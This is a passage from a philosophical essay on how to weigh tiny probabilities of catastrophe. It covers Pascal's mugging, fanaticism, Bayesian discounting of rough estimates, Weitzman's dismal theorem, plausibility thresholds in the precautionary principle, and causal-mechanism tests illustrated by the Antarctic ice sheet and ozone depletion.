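Anyone who refuses to let tiny probabilities of vast outcomes determine their choices also has to refuse some deals that look excellent. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person to whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

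Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. Under reckless theories, one should give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize. Under timid theories, one may turn down an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

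The following example counts against timidity, though timidity may seem the obvious choice. A raffle gives a one in ten chance of triggering a device that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to change the device so that it saves 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of a fault that reduces the number to 999. This change is clearly an improvement, and so is a further one that makes the device save 100,000 lives, or 998 if the fault occurs. After a thousand such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, instead of a 10% chance of saving 1,000, and the device saves no one if the fault occurs. A timid person may find the final device no better than the original, but would then have to say which of the changes was not an improvement.

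The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of a large enough finite benefit is better than the sure benefit. His main example is a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. Giving it to a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria would certainly save one life. Giving it to research on whether an exotic form of matter could sustain conscious minds in the far future has a minute chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Fanaticism favours the research, even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

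Wilkinson knows this sounds repellent, but he thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another study, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson also has an argument that doesn't rely on expected value. Suppose someone chooses the sure benefit over the gamble. The total value of the world includes everything that happened in ancient Egypt, which that person is uncertain about. He shows that if this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure benefit to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Even an opponent of fanaticism should then prefer the gamble. Their choice would depend on how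 uncertain they were about ancient Egypt, even though neither option can affect what happened there.

These are strong arguments against simple ways of avoiding fanaticism, but fanaticism has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person also has to prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. They add that someone who thinks reckless theories are probably wrong, but who deals with moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, still has to act recklessly, because so much more is at stake if those theories are true.

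A fanatic doesn't have to pay every mugger, since nobody can spend the same five dollars twice and another long shot may be better. When a stranger in one of Yudkowsky's dialogues offers to save one life on average for five dollars, the other man replies that charities working against extinction offer a better bargain. But when claims compete in this way, large enough stakes can make up for any lack of evidence, so the critics' fear about the floodgates is justified.

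### Discounting weak estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the mistake came earlier, when people took a rough estimate at face value. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) illustrates his alternative with a website that ranks beers. The site scores every beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the average rating of 3.66 stars. One five-star review therefore lifts a beer with no other reviews to only about 3.78 stars, while a hundred lift it to 4.88.

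Karnofsky does the same with the mugger. From experience, people have some idea of how much good or harm their actions do. Suppose this prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then claims that an action has a value of X in the same units, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Under Bayes's rule, the prior mean and the claimed value are each weighted by one over their variance, which is 1 for the prior and 1/X² for the claim. The adjusted value is therefore X/(X² + 1).

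This comes to 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. A threat to harm a hundred people should therefore carry less weight than a threat to harm one, unless better evidence supports it. A precise estimate of the same size would remain almost unchanged.

This is probably the most useful of the responses for sorting doomsday claims, because it judges a claim by how well supported it is, however large the predicted loss. Its weak point is the choice of prior. Karnofsky admits that he can't say whether the prior for a charity that treats children for worms should be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and nobody has figures for these averages. He trusts his intuitions more than his formula. The problem is worse for extinction. Nobody has experienced one, so a prior based on experience would count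 the absence of past extinctions against every warning, just as the track-record test does.

This result also depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence. If the curve's tails were fat enough, meaning that extreme values were much less rare, the adjusted value would no longer shrink as the claim grew.

### The dismal theorem

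How fat the tails are became the central question in a dispute among economists about climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody knows how bad a catastrophe could be. Martin Weitzman, who taught at Harvard, drew on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and made an allowance for gases that warming would itself release. He arrived at a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, if governments tightened their policies only gradually. He called these figures "unbelievably crude". His main result, which he named the dismal theorem, does not depend on them. It rests on three assumptions:

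- An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer. With the degree of risk aversion that Weitzman considered plausible, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable.
- Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. People have to estimate the spread from a finite amount of data, starting from a prior that favours no particular scale.
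- Nothing they know in advance sets a limit to the damage, so consumption could fall arbitrarily close to zero.

If people knew the spread of outcomes, the outcomes might follow a bell curve, which has thin tails. Uncertainty about the spread fattens the tails. The probability of j successive tenfold falls in consumption then shrinks only about as fast as 1/jᵐ, where m is a fixed number that is larger when people have more data. After j falls, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100ʲ times as much. However large m is, 100ʲ eventually grows faster than jᵐ. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and people today should give up almost anything to provide it.

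This is the same problem as the mugging, because the probability falls too slowly to offset the growth of the stakes. Here, though, the fat tails come from people's ignorance rather than from a number chosen by a mugger. Weitzman concludes that, other things being equal, the more speculative the tiny probabilities of a catastrophe are, the harder they are to ignore. This conflicts with every filter, because it makes the speculative nature of a danger a reason to worry about it more.

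The obvious reply is that losses are finite, since the worst outcome is that everyone dies. Weitzman accepts this and puts a floor under consumption, based on what society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. The floor is about 1% of present consumption if survival is worth 100 times annual consumption per head, and about 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times annual consumption per head. This removes the infinity, but an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times its present value at the first floor and a million times at the second, and nobody knows which figure to use.

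So the fact that real losses are finite doesn't fix the calculation by itself. But the expected loss isn't necessarily large. For any given floor, the probability of falling that far shrinks as people gather data, and with enough data it becomes too small to matter.

If the theorem requires only ignorance and unlimited damage, it ought to apply to other dangers too. Weitzman raised this objection himself and listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves), pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation. He thought climate change was more worrying than the rest, but conceded that this might be little more than raw intuition. He had a better argument for ranking it above asteroids. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to pin down the probability, and he put the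 chance of a climate cataclysm in the next two centuries at roughly ten thousand times that of a very large impact. The theorem gave him no way to rank the dangers, so he relied on what scientists knew about each.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) to Weitzman's assumption that the harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. It implies that people should spend a large part of the world's income on deflecting an asteroid that might end all consumption, however small the probability that it would hit. Hardly anyone would agree to that, and Nordhaus concluded that the theorem holds only under special conditions.

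His other argument was that people can learn in time. Extreme warming would take many decades, and if the climate turned out to be unusually sensitive, governments could find out and cut emissions faster before a catastrophe happened. A catastrophe would require a very sensitive climate, severe damage and a failure of policy. Weitzman's model has only two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away, and he acknowledges that this understates people's ability to adapt. He also warns that the long delay between emissions and warming might leave little room for correction.

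Nordhaus's argument about learning is the more important of the two for one-shot risks, because its force depends on the particular danger. An asteroid on a known orbit gives decades of warning, but it is much less clear whether AI would give any.

### Whether AI risk is a mugging

Yudkowsky came to regret inventing the name "Pascal's mugging", because people began to use it for any appeal with high stakes. He argues that Pascal's wager fails because the probability it relies on is low, and that high stakes do not make a probability low. Bengio answers the charge similarly, saying that AI researchers give a 5% chance to an outcome on the scale of extinction, which is not a tiny probability.

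Some advocates have been less careful. Karnofsky reported in 2011 that he had met numerous people who thought that charities working against human extinction must be the best to support, because the stakes were so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. That argument is a Pascal's mugging whatever the real probability is, because it doesn't depend on what the probability is.

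Using the 5% figure at all is also a problem, because someone deciding what to do needs to know the probability that their own action will change the outcome. That probability may be tiny even if the danger is large. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, uses this difference to construct a new mugging, in which a stranger in a pub wants Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than on magic powers.

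Advocates answer that the same is true of voting, a comparison that EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* records. One vote almost never decides an election, yet voting can be worthwhile because the result affects so many people. For AI, suppose that 10,000 people devote their careers to the problem and together reduce the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% (these figures are invented). Each of them lowers it by one in a million on average, which saves 8,000 of the people now alive in expectation. People put on seat belts against risks smaller than one in a million every time they drive. Somebody who contributes a single hour instead of an 80,000-hour career lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 80 billion. The effort has shrunk in the same proportion as the probability, so the hour still saves a tenth of a life in expectation, even though one in 80 billion sounds Pascalian.

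The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that each person's chance is small, but it is weaker on whether the joint effort would work. Enough votes change the result of an election, and past results show how often elections are close. Nobody has comparable evidence that 10,000 people could lower the risk from AI by one percentage point, and some of their work might raise it, for instance by helping companies build more capable systems. Karnofsky would heavily shrink a rough estimate like this. The difficulty is smaller for a government that can regulate every AI developer in its territory, because its decision isn't one of 10,000 small contributions, though it too needs a reason to think its rules would help.

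Whether evidence can defeat the argument also depends on whose lives the advocate counts. If the advocate counts only people now alive and a critic shows that the estimate for a career was a million times too high, the expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 0.008, and the advocate would have to give up the argument. If the advocate had counted 10³⁰ future lives, the same correction would leave an expected benefit of 10¹⁸ lives, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could lower that figure enough to matter.

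## Requiring a minimum plausibility before the stakes count

The mugger names a loss so large that it makes up for any lack of evidence. The most direct reply to the floodgates objection is to disregard the size of a loss until the evidence for it reaches a fixed minimum. Someone who does this can accept weaker evidence for a warning of extinction than for a warning of a poor harvest, and still ignore the street preacher.

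The minimum is a plausibility threshold, or de minimis requirement, which the philosopher Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, trace it to the legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles, such as the theft of one cent. In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration extended the idea to small probabilities. Many substances can in principle cause cancer, but the agency argued that some are so unlikely to do so in the amounts people use that regulators should ignore the risk. Carter and Peterson mention food additives with a one in 19 billion lifetime risk of cancer.

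### Hopster's version

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster worked out the reply in detail for climate change. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, builds a precautionary principle from four rules, most of which he takes from another philosopher, Daniel Steel:

- The decision tripod is Manson's: people should adopt the remedy if the damage condition and the knowledge condition both hold.
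- Proportionality requires the remedy to match the plausibility and severity of the threat.
- Uncertainty should not lead to inaction.
- Inverse linkage lowers the standard of evidence as the harm gets worse, for any given remedy.

Critics worry about inverse linkage, the rule that the more severe a harm would be, the less evidence decision-makers need before adopting a remedy. On its own, this rule would require almost no evidence from someone who predicts centuries of suffering followed by the extinction of every species. Hopster therefore gives the plausibility threshold priority over it. Decision-makers first ask whether there are good grounds for taking the threat seriously, regardless of the size of the harm. They consider severity only if such grounds exist, and it then reduces the further evidence they need before adopting the remedy.

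Hopster's example is the fear that 5G phone networks damage people's health. So many people live near the masts that the harm would be enormous if the fear were correct, and inverse linkage alone would favour switching the networks off. But he sees no credible scientific basis for the fear, so it fails to meet the threshold and the number of people exposed doesn't affect the decision. He contrasts this with proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which opponents think could go catastrophically wrong. Opponents would still have to show good grounds for the worry, but if they could, even limited evidence should be enough to hold the technology back.

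Carter and Peterson see a difficulty in letting the standard of evidence depend on how bad the harm is, because people disagree about that. The extinction of a species of Alaskan salmon is a disaster to an environmental regulator but a minor matter to a company that wants to build there, so somebody has to decide whose view sets the standard. This is less of a problem for human extinction, which would be a disaster for both.

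The threshold excludes a mugger who can only increase the number of victims, but it doesn't limit how much weight the stakes get once a claim passes. If a claim just meets a threshold of one in a million and 10³⁰ future lives are at stake, the expected loss is 10²⁴ lives, far more than from a 5% chance that everyone now alive will die. Hopster avoids this calculation by reserving his principle for dangers whose probabilities are too unclear to multiply. One such danger is the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could eventually raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres. An economist can't get a definite answer from a cost-benefit analysis that includes the collapse, but leaving it out would ignore one of the worst things that could happen.

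### Maximin and realistic outcomes

Maximin, an older rule for choosing without probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls relied on it in his theory of justice, but the economist John Harsanyi thought it absurd. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane could crash. Maximin therefore requires the New Yorker to take the bad job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the other job is. Somebody who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi objects that the rule makes behaviour depend entirely on unlikely misfortunes, no matter how little probability a person assigns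 to them.

Maximin is even less useful for doomsday claims. For any option, people can make up a story in which it ends in extinction, so all the options have the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer one over another.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner rescued the rule by restricting it. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he adapts conditions from Rawls, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. People should use maximin only if:

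1. they have no reliable information about the probabilities;
2. they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
4. the outcomes they consider are "realistic", so that only credible threats count.

The New Yorker's choice fails the first two conditions, because airlines know their accident rates and a much better job matters a great deal. So Gardiner can answer Harsanyi's main example without the realism condition. He needs that condition to exclude the invented catastrophes, which could easily meet the other three because nobody knows their probabilities, extinction is unacceptable, and most gains look small compared with survival.

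Harsanyi also argued against Rawls that maximin gives sensible advice only where it recommends much the same thing as maximising expected utility, and this argument applies here too. Gardiner's everyday case is buying insurance, and someone who insures a house against fire may well be following both rules. But calculating expected utility requires a probability, and Gardiner's rule is for people who don't have one they can trust.

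Hopster points out that people with no information about an outcome's probability could not know whether it is realistic. He therefore reads the first condition as saying that probabilities are unclear rather than absent. For example, scientists might be able to say only that the chance that an ice sheet has already become unstable is between 1% and 18%. That range is too wide for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it is enough to distinguish the risk from a fantasy.

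### Ignoring small probabilities

A threshold can apply to the probability of a disaster or to the quality of the evidence for it. The philosopher Bradley Monton favors a threshold on probability. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This would dispose of Pascal's mugging and solve the St Petersburg paradox. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the same solution to the paradox in 1714, according to the blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism*.

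In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length adds $1 to the expected winnings (a half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any price to play, and would almost certainly be ruined. A player who ignores every outcome less likely than one in a million disregards games of 20 tosses or more and values the game at a sensible $19.

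Some tiny probabilities are well worth acting on. The chance that an asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity will hit the Earth this century is perhaps one in a million or one in ten million. A cut-off of one in a million could therefore rule out looking for such asteroids, even though the estimate comes from good observations and the search costs little. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes another awkward result. People who set an outcome's probability to zero will refuse every bet on it, even a one-cent ticket that would pay a fortune.

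A threshold on evidence would not dismiss the asteroid. The philosopher David Resnik's version of precaution requires threats to be "plausible", which he distinguishes from having even a minimal probability. On his view, scientific arguments make a threat plausible by showing, for example, that it fits with what people already know, explains something or resembles a known case. People might accept such a threat as plausible even if they think it almost certainly won't happen. The alien landing in Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment is the reverse case, with a forecast probability of 80% and no evidence.

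Hopster's threshold is mainly of this second kind, though he thinks people could in principle express the evidence as a rough probability. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* also connects the two approaches, arguing that there are sometimes good epistemic reasons to round very low probabilities down to zero. If we ignore a probability of 10⁻²⁰ because nobody could know it, that reason does not apply to an equally small probability that somebody has measured.

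### Combining a probability with confidence in it

If both the probability and the evidence matter, a threshold has to combine them. Carter and Peterson give an example in which people know for certain that one activity has a 30% chance of wiping out a species of salmon, and have weak reasons to believe that another has an 80% chance of doing so. It isn't obvious which activity a regulator has the stronger case for restricting.

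Carter and Peterson show that the natural suggestion, multiplying the probability of harm by the probability that this estimate is correct, can give badly wrong results. Suppose someone estimates that a substance has a one in a billion chance of causing cancer, but the estimate has only a 1% chance of being right. Multiplying gives one in a hundred billion. The less anyone trusts the estimate, the safer the substance appears, even though an untrustworthy estimate is a poor reason to ignore a danger.

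They find it no better for a regulator to set separate thresholds for probability and confidence, ignoring a danger only if its probability is low enough and the confidence in that estimate is high enough. Suppose one danger just meets both requirements, while another is a thousand times less likely but the confidence in that estimate falls slightly short. The regulator would have to ignore the more likely danger and attend to the less likely one.

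Hopster defends multiplication. He thinks it seems wrong only because Carter and Peterson let the outcome vary, so that doubt about an estimate leaves room for something worse. In his North Sea example, scientists' models put the worst case for this century at a rise in sea level of about one metre, and doubts about the models are a reason to prepare for more. But suppose scientists have already allowed for those doubts and concluded that the worst realistic case is two metres. With the outcome fixed at two metres, weaker evidence for it makes it less credible, and multiplying gives the right result.

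This is correct about the North Sea, but it doesn't fully answer Carter and Peterson, whose example already has a fixed outcome. The harm is cancer throughout, and the worry is that its probability could be much higher than one in a billion. The multiplication goes wrong because it leaves out what happens if the estimate is mistaken. The full calculation is:

probability of harm = (chance the estimate is right × estimated probability) + (chance it is wrong × probability of harm in that case)

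In the following examples, the probabilities of harm if the estimate is wrong are invented:

| Estimated probability of harm | Chance the estimate is right | Probability of harm if it is wrong | Result of multiplying only | Full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a billion | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 billion | About 1 in 1,000 |
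| 10% | 50% | 1 in a million | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With a threshold of one in a million, multiplying alone would dismiss the first two dangers, but the full calculation would admit them. The methods agree on the last two. Doubting an estimate makes a danger more credible if the estimate was reassuring and less credible if it was alarming, so both intuitions in the dispute are right, but for different cases. Hopster's rule works for doomsday claims, where the estimates are alarming, as long as the disaster would be very unlikely if the argument for it failed.

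It is hard to estimate how likely a doomsday prophecy would be to come true if the scientists who dismiss it were wrong, and a prophet can always say that they might be. If they have a 1% chance of being wrong, and the prophecy would then have a 10% chance of coming true, its probability is one in a thousand, far above the threshold. The critic has to reply that even if a particular refutation is mistaken, the prophecy is still extremely improbable, because it is one of countless stories with nothing in their favour. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about what to believe without evidence, which no formula provides.

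Hopster's treatment of wide probability ranges raises a similar problem. If scientific evidence allows a probability of catastrophe anywhere from 0.001% to 10%, he thinks people should plan for 10%. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80,000 lives at the bottom of the range and 800 million at the top. Greater ignorance makes the range wider and the top higher, so planning for the top could favour the claims that people understand least. Hopster guards against this by requiring scientific grounds for regarding the whole range as realistic, so it isn't enough to point out that nobody has proved the probability to be lower than 10%.

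### Drawing the line

Any fixed threshold treats similar claims differently. If the threshold is one in a million, a threat to 8 billion people counts as about 8,000 expected deaths when its probability is just above the threshold and as nothing when it is just below. Critics of the precautionary principle complain that this makes decisions far too sensitive to an arbitrary choice of threshold.

Hopster answers that the boundary may be vague and disputed but still has clear examples on either side. People can tell day from night without agreeing on when dusk begins. This works well against the floodgates objection as critics usually put it, because their examples, such as alien invasions and street preachers, are meant to be clear cases. It is less helpful for AI, where the dispute is largely about which side of the line the claim falls on. Proportionality makes errors near the line less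 serious, though. Hopster suggests that the remedy might be more research if the evidence is only preliminary, and wrongly funding some research is a much smaller mistake than wrongly banning a technology.

Slicing is a more serious problem, because it lets people avoid the threshold by dividing a large risk into parts that each fall below it. Suppose that cars seriously injure 2,000 people a year as they cross roads in a country of 70 million, that everyone crosses once a day, and that failing to look makes an injury a hundred times as likely. The risk of crossing once without looking is then about eight in a million. With a threshold of one in 100,000, a pedestrian could ignore that risk every time. But someone who crossed without looking every day for 60 years would have about one chance in six of serious injury.

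Monton's proposal has this problem even in a single game. A player who ignores every outcome less likely than one in a million ignores the possibility that a St Petersburg game will last exactly 20 tosses, exactly 21, and so on. Yet the chance that it will last 20 tosses or more is nearly two in a million, which is above the cut-off. In a lottery with ten million tickets and a different prize for each, the player would have to ignore every result, because each one is below the cut-off.

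An obvious repair is to group outcomes before applying the cut-off. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for doing this, even one that lets the cut-off vary with context, either produces judgements as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or leads to circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

People manage reasonably well in ordinary life by judging a policy as a whole. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this to seat belts, arguing that a driver commits to wearing one because it reduces the overall risk from a lifetime of driving, which is not tiny. The post concludes that the seat belt example therefore does not justify sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit. Advocates of work on extinction risks compare that work to wearing a seat belt, and this conclusion weakens the comparison unless they too can point to a joint effort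 that makes a sizeable difference.

For a one-shot risk, the natural policy to consider covers a long period. A danger with one chance in two million of happening each year would be below a threshold of one in a million, but over a century the chance is one in 20,000. Separate dangers also add up. If there were 10,000 unrelated doomsday stories, each with one chance in two million of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be about 0.5%. That would be a reason for preparations that help in many kinds of disaster, such as storing food, but it wouldn't make any one of the stories more credible. (It also assumes that each story really deserves a probability as high as one in two million, which is generous to most of them.)

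### Stefánsson's proof

In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson (2018) showed that problems of this sort affect more than crude cut-offs. He starts from the fact that most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs. AI is one of his examples. Many scholars have warned that it could cause a catastrophe, but most people are happy for research to continue because it promises fewer road deaths and better medical diagnoses. A precautionary rule that allows such trade-offs must let people ignore either small differences in risk between two options or any risk below a threshold.

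Suppose that a rule overlooks differences in risk of less than one percentage point. (Stefánsson's proof needs only comparisons of likelihood, but numbers make it easier to follow.) Policy A has a 1% risk of catastrophe. Policies B, C and D have risks of 1.4%, 1.8% and 2.2%, and each has enough extra benefits to be at least as good as the policy before it. Transitivity then requires that D be at least as good as A. But the risks of A and D differ by 1.2 points, so the rule requires people to prefer A, which violates transitivity.

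A rule with a threshold can satisfy transitivity, but it violates another condition, which Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. Under this condition, if one option is at least as good as another in every part, and the parts do not affect one another, it should be at least as good overall. For example, if you would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season, you should prefer Boston for the whole year.

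The violation can arise with farm chemicals. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and four chemicals each carry a 0.3% risk of causing the same environmental catastrophe. Each has large benefits, and they do not interact. A regulator considering them one at a time should approve each one. But together they carry a risk of about 1.2%, so a regulator considering all four at once should prefer to approve none. Stefánsson argues that to follow the rule safely, regulators would have to decide simultaneously about every chemical that anyone will ever want to use, which is impossible.

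This form of the slicing problem is harder to escape. The regulator could keep a running total of the risk and refuse the fourth chemical, but that chemical is no more dangerous than the three already on the market. Similarly, a government that applied a threshold separately to AI, engineered viruses and nuclear weapons could accept each risk and end up with a total risk it would have rejected.

### What defenders can say

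Stefánsson's proof strengthens an earlier one by Martin Peterson, which assumed that some increase in the chance of ordinary benefits could exactly balance some increase in the risk of catastrophe. Defenders of precaution had already objected to this assumption. Steel argued that if people can only sort outcomes into rough classes such as "excellent", "good", "poor" and "catastrophic", any claim that two changes balance exactly is arbitrary. Stefánsson's version avoids this objection by requiring only that the benefits be at least enough to make up for the risk.

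Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that catastrophes and ordinary benefits may not be comparable at all. Stefánsson answers that things can be hard to compare in general but easy in some cases. For example, there may be no fact about whether a life with slightly more freedom and slightly less pleasure is better, but a life with vastly more pleasure and only slightly less freedom could be at least as good. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, goes further by proving that a rule that overlooks small differences conflicts with accepting even a single trade-off in which the riskier option is permissible and the difference in risk is large enough to trigger the rule. His proof doesn't assume that people can rank all their options or compare the likelihood of all events.

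Defenders who accept trade-offs therefore have to give something up, and Steel is willing to. He told Stefánsson that he reads the results as showing which principles of standard decision theory a supporter of precaution must reject. Beckstead and Thomas's proof shows that every way of valuing gambles has some unattractive feature, so thresholds can't be ruled out just because they violate one plausible condition. Giving up sub-alternative dominance seems less bad than paying every mugger, provided that regulators periodically check the combined size of the risks they have accepted.

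The results also apply only to rules for choosing between policies, and a threshold for deciding which claims to investigate need not be such a rule. Someone who has set aside four small risks can still look at them together later, but a regulator who has approved four chemicals may already have caused the damage.

Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and then applying precaution. Suppose the probability that a project causes a catastrophe could reasonably be anywhere between 0.001% and 10%. People first work out which option has the highest expected utility at each probability in that range, and discard any option that is never the best. If going ahead is best even at 10%, they go ahead. If going ahead is best at 0.001% but stopping is best at 10%, both options remain, and people can use precaution to choose between them.

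The result depends on which probabilities are reasonable. If the reasonable range for hidden aliens destroying the Earth over a weather satellite also went up to 10%, caution would require grounding the satellite. To exclude the alien risk but not the ice sheet risk, people need grounds for limiting the range. Hopster suggests looking for them in an understanding of how the disaster would come about, independent lines of evidence, historical precedents, and the level and quality of agreement among experts.

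## Requiring a causal mechanism and signs that it is under way

Hopster's list of grounds for calling a danger realistic starts with an understanding of how the disaster would come about. Henry Shue had already built a rule around this idea, which Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, applies to climate change. The rule is for disasters whose probability nobody knows. People should act promptly and vigorously against such a disaster if three conditions hold:

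1. Massive loss: the possible losses are massive.
2. Threshold likelihood: the losses are significantly likely, even if nobody can say how likely, because (a) scientists understand the mechanism that would cause them and (b) the conditions for that mechanism to work are accumulating.
3. Non-excessive costs: preventing the losses would not cost too much.

If all three hold, Shue thinks people should ignore any further questions about probability. He points out that an unknown probability is not necessarily small.

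Threshold likelihood, which may be called the mechanism condition, requires both theory and observation because neither is enough alone. Engineers understand how dams burst, but that is no reason to evacuate the valley below every dam. There is reason to evacuate if water is seeping through a dam's wall and the leak grows every week. Observation without theory would admit even more claims. Someone who believes that hidden aliens resent satellites could cite the yearly rise in the number of satellites as a sign that the conditions for an attack are accumulating, despite having no reason to think that satellites lead to attacks.

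Shue presents his conditions as jointly sufficient for a duty to act. He doesn't claim that a danger deserves no attention if it fails one of them, so anyone who rejects claims because they fail the mechanism condition is going further than he does.

### Ice and ozone

The West Antarctic ice sheet rests largely on ground below sea level, and in many places this ground slopes down towards the interior. Warm seawater melts the ice at the grounding line, where the ice leaves the ground and begins to float. As this line retreats inland, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster, so the retreat can continue even if the water gets no warmer.

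The glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that the loss of this ice would probably be the first disastrous result of burning fossil fuels. He had a mechanism, and carbon dioxide was accumulating. In 2007 the UN's climate panel still considered a collapse unlikely in this century. In 2014 researchers reported that several of the region's glaciers were retreating fast. Shue concluded that the collapse had become irreversible and would probably take another 200 to 300 years. That was a strong reading, since the title of one paper he relied on describes a collapse only as "potentially under way", and only for one glacier basin.

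If Shue is right, though, the case is awkward for his condition. According to the same paper, the ice may have started to come loose from a ridge on the seabed several decades before 1996. The last opportunity to prevent the collapse may therefore have passed before Mercer published his warning. Shue answers that people should act as soon as the condition is met, because they can't tell which opportunity is the last. But this doesn't help with a disaster that becomes unavoidable before anyone understands it.

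Shue also admits that scientists often don't know every condition required for a disaster such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. He suggests that removing one necessary condition is enough to prevent the disaster, so nobody has to understand the rest. Rising carbon dioxide appears to be necessary for several climate disasters, according to observations, theory, computer models and the geological record.

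The damage to the ozone layer is a better example of a mechanism that people understood in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

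- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the cycle unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had observed any loss of ozone, but James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air even over remote oceans, and production was growing quickly. The case therefore met both parts of the condition, a causal mechanism and signs that it was under way. By the end of the decade, the United States and a few other countries had banned most CFC sprays.

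The theory was right about the cause but badly wrong about where, when and how fast the damage would come. By 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences had cut its estimate of the eventual global ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. A year later, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third each spring. The models had left out reactions on icy cloud particles that form in the polar winter. These reactions turn harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones. Governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still confirming this explanation.

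Requiring a complete mechanism would therefore have been a mistake. The 1974 chemistry was enough to identify the dangerous chemicals, which is what governments needed to know. It was a poor guide to the size of the danger, and estimates of ozone loss were at their lowest just before scientists discovered the ozone hole.

### Whether the remedy is cheap

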